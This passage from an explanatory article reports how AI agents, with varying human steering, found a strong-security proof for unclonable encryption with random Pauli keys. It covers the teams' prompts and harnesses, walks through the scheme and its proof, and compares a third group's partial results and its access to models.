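The finished proof expands the inverse of a matrix as an infinite series. Ananth and colleagues point out that such an argument does not translate directly into a sum-of-squares proof of fixed degree, though they add that somebody might still find a sum-of-squares proof by another route. Ragavan's advice to change methods therefore moved the agents away from an approach that might never have produced this argument. A good doctoral supervisor gives similar advice, and may not know the proof but has a sense of which tools are worth trying.

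The agents also wrote the first draft of the paper. Ragavan cleaned up and reorganized the formal part and added informal explanations of the ideas. Vaikuntanathan and Aparna Gupte commented on drafts. Ragavan used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for proofreading. He also had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, write a version of the main proofs that Lean could check. He takes full responsibility for the paper's correctness.

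### Ananth and Sahai: a harness and a published prompt

Ananth had co-written several earlier papers on unclonable encryption, and Sahai directs UCLA's Center for Encrypted Functionalities. They ran Sol Ultra in Codex. Scientific American reports that they used a custom UCLA system instead of talking with the model over successive rounds.

The researchers describe the work a little differently. In the merged paper, Ananth and colleagues write that the model found the construction and proof in "extended conversations with the authors," a phrase they apply to both teams. They add that the work relied in part on harness ideas they had generated, drawing on the UCLA Moonshot Harness and OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt. This suggests that Ananth and Sahai modeled their own instructions on these two, and perhaps never ran the UCLA software itself. It also suggests that they stayed more involved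 than the magazine's contrast implies.

The Moonshot Harness comes out of a project that Sahai leads with the computer scientists Kai-Wei Chang, Raghu Meka, Nanyun (Violet) Peng and Wei Wang and the mathematician Terence Tao. In April 2026 the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds ambitious university research, awarded the project a $250,000 seed grant. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientists, Mathematician Terence Tao Awarded Laude Moonshots Grant* (2026) describes a design with two parts. In an exploration mode, a model speculates freely about hidden patterns and open questions. A verification layer then evaluates the model's ideas with the help of formal proof systems that check each step. The team also wanted the system to work through whole textbooks, generate new problems and learn from failed attempts.

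These were plans at the start of a six-month project, and the harness that existed by the summer may have done less. The Laude Institute's *Accelerating the Queen of Sciences* describes the project as training AI systems inside formal proof environments. But when the team entered its harness in a benchmark for research mathematics in June, the base model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The harness therefore ran an existing commercial model, and moving its ideas to a newer one would not have required any training. The benchmark's organizers name 14 developers, all at UCLA, and say where to find the source code. Beyond the code, the developers have said little about how the harness divides up the work. Scientific American says it helps AI models pursue possible solutions and criticize them.

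OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is more explicit. It defines every term of the conjecture and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It also lists results that would not count, such as proofs for special kinds of network or a reduction to some other unproved conjecture. The remaining instructions are about managing up to 64 agents.

OpenAI asked for a varied set of approaches at the start, and told the root agent not to let most of the other agents know which approach was the current favourite. Otherwise they might all converge on the same attractive but incomplete idea. The root agent was to keep a register of approaches, grouped by their mathematical content, and to move agents elsewhere if too many were in one group. If an approach came to depend on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the root agent had to mark it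 blocked and reopen it only if someone proposed a new mechanism.

Other agents had to try to refute every candidate proof. OpenAI gave them a list of likely errors to look for, including circular use of a statement equivalent to the conjecture. It also told the root agent to reject status reports and any claim that an unproved step was "routine". The model could search the web for standard background but not for a solution, and it could return only a complete proof that the other agents had failed to refute. OpenAI told it to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, but The Decoder reports that it needed less than one.

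Ananth and Sahai could not have used OpenAI's prompt unchanged, because it asked for a proof of one exact statement, while the encryption problem required the model to find a scheme and prove it secure. A promising scheme could turn out to be insecure, as the parity of BB84 states had. Telling the model to assume that a proof exists is riskier here, because an insecure scheme has no proof of security. How Ananth and Sahai dealt with this is not public.

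According to Scientific American, their paper credits the model with the construction and the main ideas of the proof. The model also wrote a preliminary draft. Ananth and Sahai refined it, verified the argument and took responsibility for the claims. Just before they had to post the paper, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. The construction the model first proposed was essentially the one Botteron and colleagues had published. The larger set of keys and the proof of strong security were new.

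### Who did what

| | Ragavan | Ananth and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Way of running the model | Conversation, in stretches of two hours | Codex, with ideas from a harness and from OpenAI's prompt |
| Rounds needed | Six | Not public |
| Redirecting the search | Ragavan, between stretches | Not public |
| Encryption scheme | Proposed by the model | Proposed by the model |
| Type of proof | Ragavan pushed for simple spectral bounds | Credited to the model |
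| First draft | Written by the model | Written by the model |
| Human work afterwards | Checking, reorganizing, adding explanations | Checking, refining, recognizing the earlier scheme |

The teams differed most clearly in who managed the search. Ragavan did by hand much of what OpenAI assigned to the root agent in its prompt. He asked for several approaches, checked the results periodically, and moved the agents to another method when the bounds were no longer improving quickly. With a harness, researchers write instructions for such decisions in advance. This saves them time, but general instructions cannot include a judgement that depends on what the agents have just found. For example, an instruction to move agents out of an overcrowded approach might have taken them away from sums of squares, but it would not have directed them to spectral bounds in particular.

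It is unclear whether Ragavan's advice was necessary. His solution came soon after it, which suggests that it helped. But Ananth and Sahai found a proof that Ragavan calls essentially identical to his own, with only one substantive difference, in how the two papers prove one lemma. They do not mention having had to steer the model away from another method. If they gave no such hint, the model could find this proof without one. They may have put hints in their prompts, though, and two successes are too few to show how much either approach improved the odds.

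In their merged paper, Ananth and colleagues report the use of AI in a short table. They answer "no" for asking the research question and "yes" for coming up with the approach, developing the proof, writing, checking for bugs and other supporting tasks. The table covers both teams and shows only whether AI took part in each activity, so it doesn't show that Ragavan pushed for spectral bounds. His own statement is more informative because it gives the order of events, including the rounds that fell short.

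The humans therefore worked mostly at the start and end of the process. They used their knowledge of the field to choose an important open question, and afterwards they made sure that the answer was correct and that others could follow it. In between, Ragavan made at least one technical decision that affected the outcome. Ananth and Sahai may have done so too, but their published account is not detailed enough to tell.

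### What the teams have not released

The two July papers and the merged paper include neither the prompts nor a transcript. Ragavan's statement doesn't quote the conversation, so it's unclear whether he only named spectral bounds or explained how they might apply. The only figure for his running time is the estimate from the two-hour stretches, and there is none for Ananth and Sahai. Neither team has reported the number of tokens, the cost, or the number of agents. Ananth and Sahai may not have used the default of four agents, since their model prompt allowed for 64.

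OpenAI's prompt and the June harness code are public, but OpenAI wrote the prompt for a graph theory problem, and the UCLA team built that version of the harness around an older model. Anyone repeating Ananth and Sahai's run would have to guess how they combined and changed the two. Ragavan's run would be even harder to repeat, because his redirections depended on what the agents had already produced.

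It is also unknown whether the agents could search the web, because neither team states its rule on searching. OpenAI had restricted searching in its own run. The model may have found the paper by Botteron and colleagues during a run, seen it in training, or arrived at the same construction without it. A transcript might at least have shown whether the model looked the paper up.

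## The published scheme and its security proof

Ananth and colleagues published the full scheme and its proof in their merged paper, though the prompts remain private. The scheme uses the key set from Ragavan's July version. The proof is short and requires little beyond linear algebra.

### The scheme

The key is a randomly chosen n-qubit Pauli operator other than the identity. Alice encodes her bit in the sign of this operator's measurement outcome.

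1. To make a key, Alice draws one of the letters I, X, Y and Z for each qubit. If every letter is I, she draws again.
2. To encrypt a bit, she draws a sign, +1 or −1, for each qubit. The signs are random, except that the ones at positions with an X, Y or Z must multiply to +1 if the bit is 0 and to −1 if it is 1.
3. She prepares each qubit in the state that gives the chosen sign when someone measures its letter. For Z these states are |0⟩ and |1⟩, for X they are |+⟩ and |−⟩, and for Y they are (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − i|1⟩)/√2. Where the letter is I, she sends |0⟩ or |1⟩ at random.
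4. To decrypt, the recipient measures each qubit according to its letter, ignores the positions with an I, and multiplies the outcomes.

Suppose Alice encrypts the bit 1 in two qubits with the key X⊗Z (X on the first qubit and Z on the second). The two signs must multiply to −1, so she sends either |+⟩|1⟩ or |−⟩|0⟩, each with probability 1/2. The recipient measures X on the first qubit and Z on the second. He gets +1 and −1 for the first state and −1 and +1 for the second, so the product is −1 either way. For the bit 0, Alice would have sent |+⟩|0⟩ or |−⟩|1⟩.

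Under this key, neither qubit alone reveals anything about the bit. Whatever the bit is, the first qubit is equally likely to be |+⟩ or |−⟩, and the second is equally likely to be |0⟩ or |1⟩. If a cloner gives one qubit to Bob and the other to Charlie, each of them can therefore only guess the bit.

Averaged over Alice's random signs, the ciphertext for the bit m under the key P is the mixed state

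ρ = (I + (−1)ᵐ P) / 2ⁿ

In the example this is (I − X⊗Z)/4. The I term alone would describe completely random qubits, so all the information about the bit is in the second term. Measuring any other usable Pauli operator on this state, even one that commutes with P, gives +1 and −1 equally often. The cloner therefore has to preserve the outcome of one measurement out of 4ⁿ − 1, in two places at once, without knowing which one.

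The new scheme uses the same encoding as the 2024 anticommuting scheme, but with 20 qubits it has about 1.1 trillion keys instead of 40. It also avoids the weakness of the parity of BB84 states, because no operator except the identity commutes with every key.

### The bound

For every n and every attack, Ananth and colleagues prove that

Pr[Bob and Charlie are both right] ≤ 1/2 + (1/2)·√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

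| Qubits | Possible keys | Upper bound on the attackers' winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 1,048,575 | 0.516 |
| 20 | About 1.1 trillion | 0.5005 |

For more than a few qubits, the −1 under the root has little effect, and the bound on the advantage is about ½ · 2^(−n/2), which halves with every two additional qubits. The lower bound of Broadbent, Culf and Rochette implies that this can be improved by at most a constant factor.

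The constant is probably not the best possible. With one qubit, the keys are X, Y and Z, which all anticommute, so the scheme is the anticommuting one with three keys. The attackers' best winning probability in that case is known to be exactly 1/2 + 1/(2√3), or about 0.789, well below the 0.908 in the table.

### Rewriting the game

The proof starts by changing how Alice produces the ciphertext. She prepares n entangled pairs of qubits, each in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, keeps one qubit of each pair and sends the others to the cloner. Then she measures the key's Pauli operator on the qubits she kept. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it leaves the cloner's qubits in exactly the mixed state that encrypts the corresponding bit. (An odd number of Ys reverses the sign, so the proof uses the transpose of the operator on Alice's side.) To the attackers, this looks the same as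 the original game.

Alice's measurement and the cloner's attack act on different qubits, so their order makes no difference, and Alice can wait until the cloner has finished. Alice, Bob and Charlie then each hold part of one quantum state. Alice draws and announces the key, and each of the three makes a measurement whose outcome is +1 or −1. The attackers win if all three outcomes are equal. Bhattacharyya and Culf had replaced the game in much the same way for random bases.

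Write P for Alice's operator, B for Bob's measurement and C for Charlie's, with a subscript k for the key, and let K be the number of keys. The product PₖBₖ has the value +1 when Bob is right and −1 when he is wrong. The proof averages such products over all keys:

| Operator | Definition | Its average value in the shared state |
|---|---|---|
| E_B, Bob's correctness | Average over k of PₖBₖ | 2·Pr[Bob is right] − 1 |
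| E_C, Charlie's correctness | Average over k of PₖCₖ | 2·Pr[Charlie is right] − 1 |
| D, their disagreement | I minus the average over k of BₖCₖ | 2·Pr[they disagree] |

These three operators determine the attackers' chance of winning. With a single bit, Bob and Charlie disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. Adding their individual success rates counts every round in which both are right twice, and every round in which they disagree once. So

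Pr[both right] = ½ (Pr[Bob is right] + Pr[Charlie is right] − Pr[they disagree])

In terms of the operators, this becomes

Pr[both right] = ½ + ½⟨G⟩, where G = ½(E_B + E_C − D)

and ⟨G⟩ is the average value of G in the shared state. If t is the largest eigenvalue of G, the attackers therefore win with probability at most ½ + ½t. With γ = 2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1), the theorem follows if t is at most √γ.

This gives the attackers slightly more freedom than they have in the real game, because t covers every state that three parties could share, while Alice's qubits in the real game come from maximally entangled pairs. t also allows Bob's and Charlie's systems to be any size, so they can't get around the bound with extra qubits or entanglement prepared in advance.

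Bounding t is hard because E_B, E_C and D are operators and need not commute. Bob can choose a completely different measurement for each key, and there may be no state in which all three operators have definite values, so one cannot treat them as three numbers and maximize t.

### Bounding the product of the two correctness operators

The second step bounds what happens when one applies both correctness operators in turn:

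‖E_B E_C‖ ≤ 2ⁿ/K = γ

The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which an operator can stretch a vector. E_B and E_C each have norm at most 1, and E_B reaches 1 if Bob holds the whole ciphertext and decrypts it honestly. The inequality implies that no single state can make both close to 1. With 20 qubits, the norm of the product is below one in a million.

This is a form of the monogamy of entanglement, which says that Alice's qubits cannot be maximally entangled with both Bob's and Charlie's. Suppose Bob and Charlie both use the honest decryption measurement. Then E_B is almost exactly the projection onto the state in which Alice's qubits are maximally entangled with Bob's, and E_C is almost exactly the same projection with Charlie in Bob's place. The product of the two projections has norm 1/2ⁿ, which is nearly equal to γ, so this step can hardly be improved.

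The two July papers prove the inequality in different ways, and the merged paper includes both proofs. Ragavan's uses the pattern of commuting and anticommuting operators. Each term of E_B E_C has the form PⱼBⱼPₖCₖ, for two keys j and k. Bob's and Charlie's operators act on different systems and commute with each other and with Alice's, so only the order of Pⱼ and Pₖ matters. Swapping those two multiplies the term by a sign sⱼₖ, which is +1 if they commute and −1 if they anticommute. This gives

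E_B E_C = (1/K²) Σ sⱼₖ (PₖCₖ)(PⱼBⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of keys. For one qubit, the signs are as follows, with I included to complete the pattern:

| | I | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | + | + | + | + |
| X | + | + | − | − |
| Y | + | − | + | − |
| Z | + | − | − | + |

Any two different rows agree in two places and differ in two, so they are perpendicular as vectors. The matrix therefore stretches every vector by a factor of exactly 2, whereas a 4 × 4 matrix of plus signs stretches some vectors by a factor of 4. For n qubits the factors are 2ⁿ and 4ⁿ. Leaving out the row and column for I cannot increase the norm.

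The sum is now a product of three matrices: a row of K blocks PₖCₖ, the matrix of signs, and a column of K blocks PⱼBⱼ. The row and the column each have norm at most √K, because every block has norm at most 1, and the sign matrix has norm 2ⁿ. Multiplying these norms and dividing by K² gives a bound of √K · 2ⁿ · √K / K², which is 2ⁿ/K. Without the swap, the sign matrix would have contained only plus signs and had norm K, giving a useless bound of 1.

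Ananth and Sahai used orthogonality instead. Two different Pauli operators P and P′ satisfy Tr(PP′) = 0, where the trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, while Tr(P²) = 2ⁿ. They first prove a general lemma, which for these operators reads

‖E_B E_C‖² ≤ ‖Tr_A(E_B²)‖ · ‖Tr_A(E_C²)‖

Here Tr_A traces out Alice's qubits, leaving an operator on the receiver's system. The lemma follows from writing both operators as blocks, one for each pair of basis states of Alice's qubits, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum. Expanding E_B² gives K² terms of the form Tr(PⱼPₖ)BⱼBₖ/K². All but K vanish, and the rest sum to at most 2ⁿ/K. The same bound holds for Charlie, so the product has norm at most 2ⁿ/K.

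Only this step depends on which Pauli operators serve as keys, and putting older key sets into Ragavan's calculation shows the advantage of the new one. For the parity of BB84 states, the matrix of signs has norm 2ⁿ and there are 2ⁿ keys, so the bound on the product is 1. The theorem then gives no security guarantee, as expected, because that scheme is insecure. If all K keys anticommute with one another, the matrix has a plus on the diagonal and a minus everywhere else, and its norm is K − 2 when K is at least 4. Dividing by K gives a number close to 1, so this argument cannot prove that the anticommuting scheme is weakly secure, although it may well be.

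### The coin-flipping cloner

The product bound alone does not prove the theorem. If the cloner tosses a coin to decide who gets the ciphertext, each receiver is right three quarters of the time, so E_B and E_C both average 2·¾ − 1 = ½.

If one ignored D, these averages would give a winning probability of ½ + ¼(½ + ½), which is ¾. The attackers actually win half the time. Their guesses differ in half of all rounds, so D has the average value 1, and

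⟨G⟩ = ½(½ + ½ − 1) = 0

The product bound does not rule out this strategy. Whichever way the coin lands, one receiver's outcome matches Alice's perfectly and the other's is unrelated to it. The average of E_B E_C is therefore zero, although each factor averages ½.

Choosing the keys differently would not help. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, Botteron and colleagues prove that, for every one-bit scheme with correct decryption, a bound based only on how often each receiver is right cannot go below 3/4. They call this the "curse of 3/4" and studied it because earlier versions of some papers in the field had relied on such a bound.

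A proof must therefore take the disagreement into account. The useful fact is that Bob can be right while Charlie is wrong only in rounds where they disagree, so their success rates cannot differ by more than their rate of disagreement. In operator form,

−D ≤ E_B − E_C ≤ D

where an inequality between operators means that the average values satisfy it in every state. To prove this, one checks it for each key and then averages. For a single key, PₖBₖ and PₖCₖ do commute, so the events "Bob is right" and "Charlie is wrong" have a joint probability, and that probability cannot be negative.

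### Giving more weight to agreement

Ananth and colleagues now insert a third operator between E_B and E_C:

F = 2t(2tI + D)⁻¹

F leaves a state unchanged if Bob and Charlie never disagree on it, and shrinks states on which they often disagree. If a state has a definite value of D, with corresponding disagreement rate r, then F multiplies it by t/(t + r). For t = 0.01, the factor is 1 if they never disagree, one half if they disagree 1% of the time, about 0.09 at 10%, and about 0.02 at 50%.

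F acts on the shared state before anyone measures, and its effect depends on how often Bob and Charlie would disagree, averaged over all keys. With the coin-flipping cloner, this rate is about 50% in both branches of the coin toss, so F shrinks both to about 2% of their size for t = 0.01. Discarding the rounds in which Bob and Charlie disagree would instead leave, with this cloner, only rounds that the attackers win.

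The product bound has to survive the insertion, and in general it might not. For instance, the projections onto |0⟩ and |1⟩ multiply to zero, but if one puts the projection onto |+⟩ between them, the result has norm ½. Here, however,

‖E_B F E_C‖ ≤ γ

To see why, let M be the average over k of BₖCₖ, so that D = I − M. Expanding the inverse as a geometric series gives

F = (1 − q)(I + qM + q²M² + q³M³ + …), where q = 1/(1 + 2t)

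The coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so F is a weighted average of the powers of M. It is enough to bound E_B Mˡ E_C for each power l.

Take l = 2. M² is an average, over pairs of keys j and k, of BⱼCⱼBₖCₖ, which equals BⱼBₖCⱼCₖ because Bob's operators commute with Charlie's. E_B involves only Alice and Bob, so Charlie's operators can move past it to the left. E_C involves only Alice and Charlie, so Bob's can move past it to the right. Each term becomes

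CⱼCₖ (E_B E_C) BⱼBₖ

The outer operators have norm at most 1, so the norm of the whole term is at most ‖E_B E_C‖, which is at most γ. The same argument applies to every other power, so the weighted average of the terms is also at most γ.

The proof depends on the rule that Bob and Charlie cannot communicate. Under this rule, each receiver's measurement acts only on his own system, so Bob's operators commute with Charlie's. Bob's own measurements for different keys need not commute, so the proof never changes the order within BⱼBₖ.

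### The last step

The end of the proof uses the identity (x + y)² = (x − y)² + 4xy. It's easiest to follow if one first pretends that E_B, E_C and D are ordinary numbers x, y and δ. By the definition of G, x + y = 2t + δ. The difference x − y is at most δ in size, and the product xy is at most γ. So

(2t + δ)² = (x − y)² + 4xy ≤ δ² + 4γ

Expanding the left side and cancelling δ² leaves 4t² + 4tδ ≤ 4γ. Since δ is not negative, t² ≤ γ, which is the required bound.

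For operators, one line of this fails. Even if R = E_B − E_C lies between −D and D, R² can exceed D² in some states. A small example is the matrix D with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) together with the matrix R with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both D − R and D + R are positive, but D² − R² has rows (4, 3) and (3, 2), and its determinant is −1, so it is negative in some direction. With F in the middle, a usable inequality does hold:

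R F R ≤ 2tD

The proof starts from the fact that D + R and D − R are both positive. The block matrix with rows (D, R) and (R, D) is therefore positive too, and adding 2tI to its lower right block keeps it positive. A standard criterion for block matrices then gives R(D + 2tI)⁻¹R ≤ D, and multiplying by 2t gives the inequality above.

Now take a state ψ in which G has its largest value t. (If t is zero or negative, the attackers do no better than guessing and there is nothing to prove.) In this state, applying E_B + E_C has the same effect as applying 2tI + D. With F inserted, the identity reads

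⟨(E_B + E_C) F (E_B + E_C)⟩ = ⟨R F R⟩ + 4 Re⟨E_B F E_C⟩

where the brackets denote averages in ψ and Re the real part. On the left side, F cancels one of the two factors 2tI + D and leaves 2t, so the left side equals 4t² + 2t⟨D⟩. On the right, the first term is at most 2t⟨D⟩ and the second is at most 4γ. Therefore

4t² + 2t⟨D⟩ ≤ 2t⟨D⟩ + 4γ

The disagreement terms cancel regardless of their size, leaving t² ≤ γ. The attackers therefore win with probability at most ½ + ½√γ. With two qubits, γ is 4/15, so t is at most 0.516 and the winning probability is at most 0.758, as in the table.

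The cancellation also explains the form of F. The filter's strength depends on t, the quantity the proof bounds, so disagreement contributes 2t⟨D⟩ to both sides. A stronger or weaker filter would generally leave a remainder.

### The two July versions

The original papers use slightly different keys, as Botteron and colleagues explain in a comparison with their own work. Ananth and Sahai required the first letter to be X or Y and allowed any letters after it. Ragavan allowed every operator except the identity.

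| | Ananth and Sahai | Ragavan |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | X or Y first, then any letters | Any letters, but not all I |
| Number of keys, K | 2^(2n−1) | 4ⁿ − 1 |
| Bound on winning | 1/2 + 2^(−(n+1)/2) | 1/2 + (1/2)√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1)) |
| Value for 1 qubit | 1 | 0.908 |
| Value for 10 qubits | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| Value for 20 qubits | 0.5007 | 0.5005 |
| How they bound ‖E_B E_C‖ | Pauli operators are orthogonal | Pauli operators have a balanced commutation pattern |

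Both formulas can be written as 1/2 + ½√(2ⁿ/K), where K is the number of keys. Ragavan's version has about twice as many keys, so its bound on the advantage is smaller by a factor of about √2. Ananth and Sahai's scheme needs one extra qubit to make up the difference. With a single qubit, their only keys are X and Y, and their bound is 1, which is trivial.

Their restriction makes the scheme a little simpler to run. The recipient always measures the first qubit, so Alice can draw all the other signs freely and then choose the first one to give the required product. The number of keys is also a power of two, so 2n − 1 random bits specify a key and Alice never has to redraw.

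A smaller difference comes at the end of the proof. Ananth and Sahai work with the state ψ above, in which G takes its largest value. Ragavan sets t to √γ from the start and shows, with the same operator F up to a constant factor, that G cannot exceed √γ in any state. This avoids picking out a particular state, but the inequalities are the same. Ragavan's phrase "essentially identical" is fair at this level of detail, because both papers combine the same three averaged operators, insert the same weight, expand it in the same series and finish with the same identity.

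Ragavan's paper also improves the March bound for Haar-measure encryption. In that scheme, Alice can encode her bit in the first qubit and then apply a uniformly random quantum operation to all n qubits. Ragavan shows that this scheme satisfies the same bound as the Pauli scheme.

The argument turns any attack on the Haar scheme into an attack on the Pauli scheme. For each Pauli key P, an operation U_P turns a measurement of Z on the first qubit into a measurement of P, so the Pauli scheme is the Haar scheme restricted to these operations. The attackers agree on a random operation V beforehand. The cloner applies V to the Pauli ciphertext, and once Alice reveals P, Bob and Charlie act as if the key were U_P followed by V. This combined operation is uniformly random, so the attack succeeds exactly as often as it would against the Haar scheme. Ragavan claims no originality for this part, which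 applies techniques from earlier papers.

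## A third group's partial results and unequal access to models

*Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, a third paper on the same kind of encryption, appeared about a week after the submissions of 23 July. Pierre Botteron, Sébastien Designolle and Omar Fawzi wrote it in Lyon, at the French computer science institute INRIA and the École normale supérieure. Botteron was also the first author of the 2024 paper on anticommuting keys. In May 2026 the three had the idea of allowing any set of Pauli operators as keys, and the sets they studied included the full set that Ragavan used. By the time they posted their paper, the other two had proved strong security for such schemes. Botteron and colleagues call those results concurrent and independent, and describe their own guarantees for the full set as partial.

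### Which game each bound is about

The Lyon group proved most of its bounds for a *monogamy game*. In this version of the encryption game, the attackers prepare the whole state that Alice, Bob and Charlie share, including Alice's qubits, and Alice then measures her part.

Upper bounds for this game also hold for encryption, but lower bounds do not necessarily, because the attackers cannot choose the state of Alice's qubits when she encrypts.

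The paper also includes two other games. The *pairwise game* averages Bob's and Charlie's chances of being right, regardless of whether they are right in the same round. In the *distinguishing game*, a single eavesdropper guesses the bit without ever learning the key, so this game tests only ordinary secrecy.

| Result | Game | Consequence for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| With any K Pauli keys, attackers can win with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2√K) | Monogamy | Limits what a proof through this game can show |
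| With any correct one-bit scheme, attackers can reach at least 3/4 | Pairwise | Rules out a type of proof, but breaks no scheme |
| Attackers with systems of dimension at most d win with probability at most 1/2 + d√(2ⁿ)/(2√K) | Monogamy | The same bound holds |
| With many anticommuting keys, attackers win with probability at most about 0.556 | Monogamy | The same bound holds (numerical value) |
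| With the full set, an eavesdropper is right with probability at most about 1/2 + ½ · 0.683ⁿ | Distinguishing | Ordinary secrecy only |

The first result uses a simple strategy in which Bob and Charlie always name the same bit, and the attackers prepare Alice's qubits in the state that most favours this bit, averaged over the keys. The squared eigenvalues of a sum of K different Pauli operators average K, so at least one eigenvalue has absolute value √K or more. In the corresponding state, the average of Alice's outcome has absolute value at least 1/√K, which gives the attackers an advantage of at least 1/(2√K).

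For anticommuting keys, every eigenvalue of the sum has size exactly √K. If the 2024 conjecture is true, these keys are therefore the best possible in the monogamy game for a given number of keys, though not for a given number of qubits.

For the full set, the same strategy has an advantage of about ½ · 0.683ⁿ. The theorem of Ananth and colleagues also applies to the monogamy game and limits the advantage to about ½ · 0.707ⁿ. With 20 qubits, the best possible advantage in this game is therefore between about 0.024% and 0.049%.

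Botteron and colleagues suspected that their simple strategy was optimal, because they had found nothing better in numerical searches. The strategy can't be optimal for the full set when n is large. Broadbent, Culf and Rochette had proved in 2025 that attackers can always achieve an advantage of order 0.707ⁿ, which eventually exceeds ½ · 0.683ⁿ.

### How close the Lyon group came

The bound for attackers of limited dimension comes closest to the July theorem. For the full set, the bound on their advantage is about ½ · d/√(2ⁿ), where d is the largest dimension that Bob's or Charlie's system may have. If each can hold m qubits, d = 2ᵐ. If Alice uses 20 qubits and each receiver can hold two, the attackers' advantage is at most 0.2%. If each can hold ten, half the number needed to store the whole ciphertext, the bound on their winning probability is 1 and so guarantees nothing.

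With d = 1, the formula gives almost exactly the bound that the other two teams proved for attackers of any size. The Lyon group lacked a way to remove the factor d.

Their proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of an operator by adding up the squares of all its eigenvalues. This sum is easy to compute because different Pauli operators are orthogonal, a fact that Ananth and Sahai also used. But the number of eigenvalues grows with the size of Bob's and Charlie's systems, and the bound grows with it.

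A sharper estimate of the same operator would not have helped, because the group began the proof by replacing the term for agreement between Bob and Charlie with its maximum value, as though they always agreed. That reduces the problem to the pairwise game, where sending the ciphertext to a randomly chosen receiver scores 3/4. This strategy needs systems of dimension 2ⁿ + 1, one more than the ciphertext's, so the bound must become useless at about that size. The group also tried keeping the agreement term, but got no useful bound from their estimate. Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai kept the term and used the filter F to control it.

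The Lyon group also calculated upper bounds for small numbers of qubits using the first level of the NPA hierarchy. The table compares these bounds with the simple strategy and the July theorem for the full set of keys in the monogamy game.

| Qubits | Simple strategy | First-level NPA bound | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.908 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.669 | 0.678 |
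| 4 | 0.607 | 0.644 | 0.625 |

The numerical bound is tighter than the theorem's for up to three qubits but weaker at four. It can never improve much, because Botteron and colleagues proved that the first level, which considers products of at most two measurements, cannot give an asymptotic bound below 5/8 for any set of Pauli keys. Among Pauli keys, anticommuting ones give the lowest first-level bound, and even that tends to 5/8. This calculation therefore could never have proved the full set secure, although the full set is secure.

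Higher levels give better bounds but are much harder to compute. For the anticommuting scheme, the group made the third level manageable by using the fact that relabelling the keys or exchanging Bob and Charlie changes nothing essential. With these two symmetries, the large matrix splits into blocks whose size does not depend on the number of keys, and one can let that number go to infinity. In this limit, the bound on the attackers' winning probability is 5/8 at the first level, about 0.580 at the second and about 0.556 at the third. The conjectured limit is 1/2. The group also used the third level to confirm the conjecture numerically for up to 40 keys, compared with the 2024 team's 17. The fourth level was too slow to compute beyond ten keys.

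These results did not prove even weak security of the anticommuting scheme, because weak security requires the advantage to shrink and not stay at 5.6%. They did make the conjecture more believable.

The group ended by conjecturing that three further families of keys are strongly secure. One of them uses only the letters I, X and Z, so the recipient never has to measure Y. Ragavan had in effect already proved the conjecture for this family. He notes that his proof works for any set of Pauli keys without the identity, as long as the number of keys exceeds 2ⁿ by a factor that grows faster than any polynomial. This family has 3ⁿ − 1 keys, which is more than enough. The other two families repeat some operators, so counting the keys does not settle whether they are secure.

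### Who had which model

All three groups used AI, but the Lyon group had weaker models and gave them a smaller part of the work. The researchers did the research themselves but had "extended discussions" with the models on some sections, particularly about the general lower bound, the bound for attackers of limited dimension and the analysis of the anticommuting scheme. ChatGPT drafted the technical appendix and the sections on the anticommuting scheme and the numerical bounds. The researchers refined these drafts and wrote the rest of the paper.

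| Group | Main models | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi | GPT-5.5 Free and Plus, Gemini 3.5 Free | Not disclosed |
| Ragavan | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, with Claude Fable 5 for proofreading | ChatGPT Pro: UK AISI alignment project and Simons Institute. Claude Max: Jane Street |
| Ananth and Sahai | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, with harness ideas | Not disclosed |

AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Jane Street is a trading firm. In July, Ragavan named only these two as supporters of his subscriptions. The merged paper adds the Simons Institute and mentions that he did part of the work while a student researcher at Google Quantum AI.

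Sahai knew from his own project how to organize a long run, an advantage that a subscription does not provide. He is a principal investigator of the UCLA harness and leads the project behind it, which won one of eight seed grants awarded from 125 proposals. According to UCLA Samueli, many of the same researchers also belong to a related project with a three-year, $5 million grant from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Ananth and Sahai do not say that either grant paid for their July run.

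The subscriptions were not very expensive. Fritz AI's *ChatGPT Pricing in 2026* (2026) lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month and a Pro plan at $100 in late April. Those prices date from before GPT-5.6, so Ragavan's sponsors may have paid different amounts in July. Developers could also pay by use. Techzine gives Sol's launch price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that rate, four agents each writing a million tokens would cost $120 for the output alone. The actual cost of the two successful runs is not public.

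Price also does not fully explain why the Lyon group used an older model. From 9 July, a Plus subscription included Sol in ChatGPT and, according to Notebookcheck (2026), in Codex as well. Someone in the group had Plus, but the paper, posted about three weeks later, names only GPT-5.5. Perhaps the work was nearly finished by 9 July, or perhaps nobody thought of starting again with a new model.

At the launch, free users got only Terra. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that free users' default model would be Luna, the smallest of the family, with unlimited text chats. They still did not get the model that had found the proofs.

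### Did access decide the outcome?

Both teams with Sol Ultra found a complete proof soon after the model's release, while a group with older models had worked on the same keys since May and had only partial results. The stronger model may well explain the difference in results, but the groups also differed in other ways, and three cases are too few to separate the causes.

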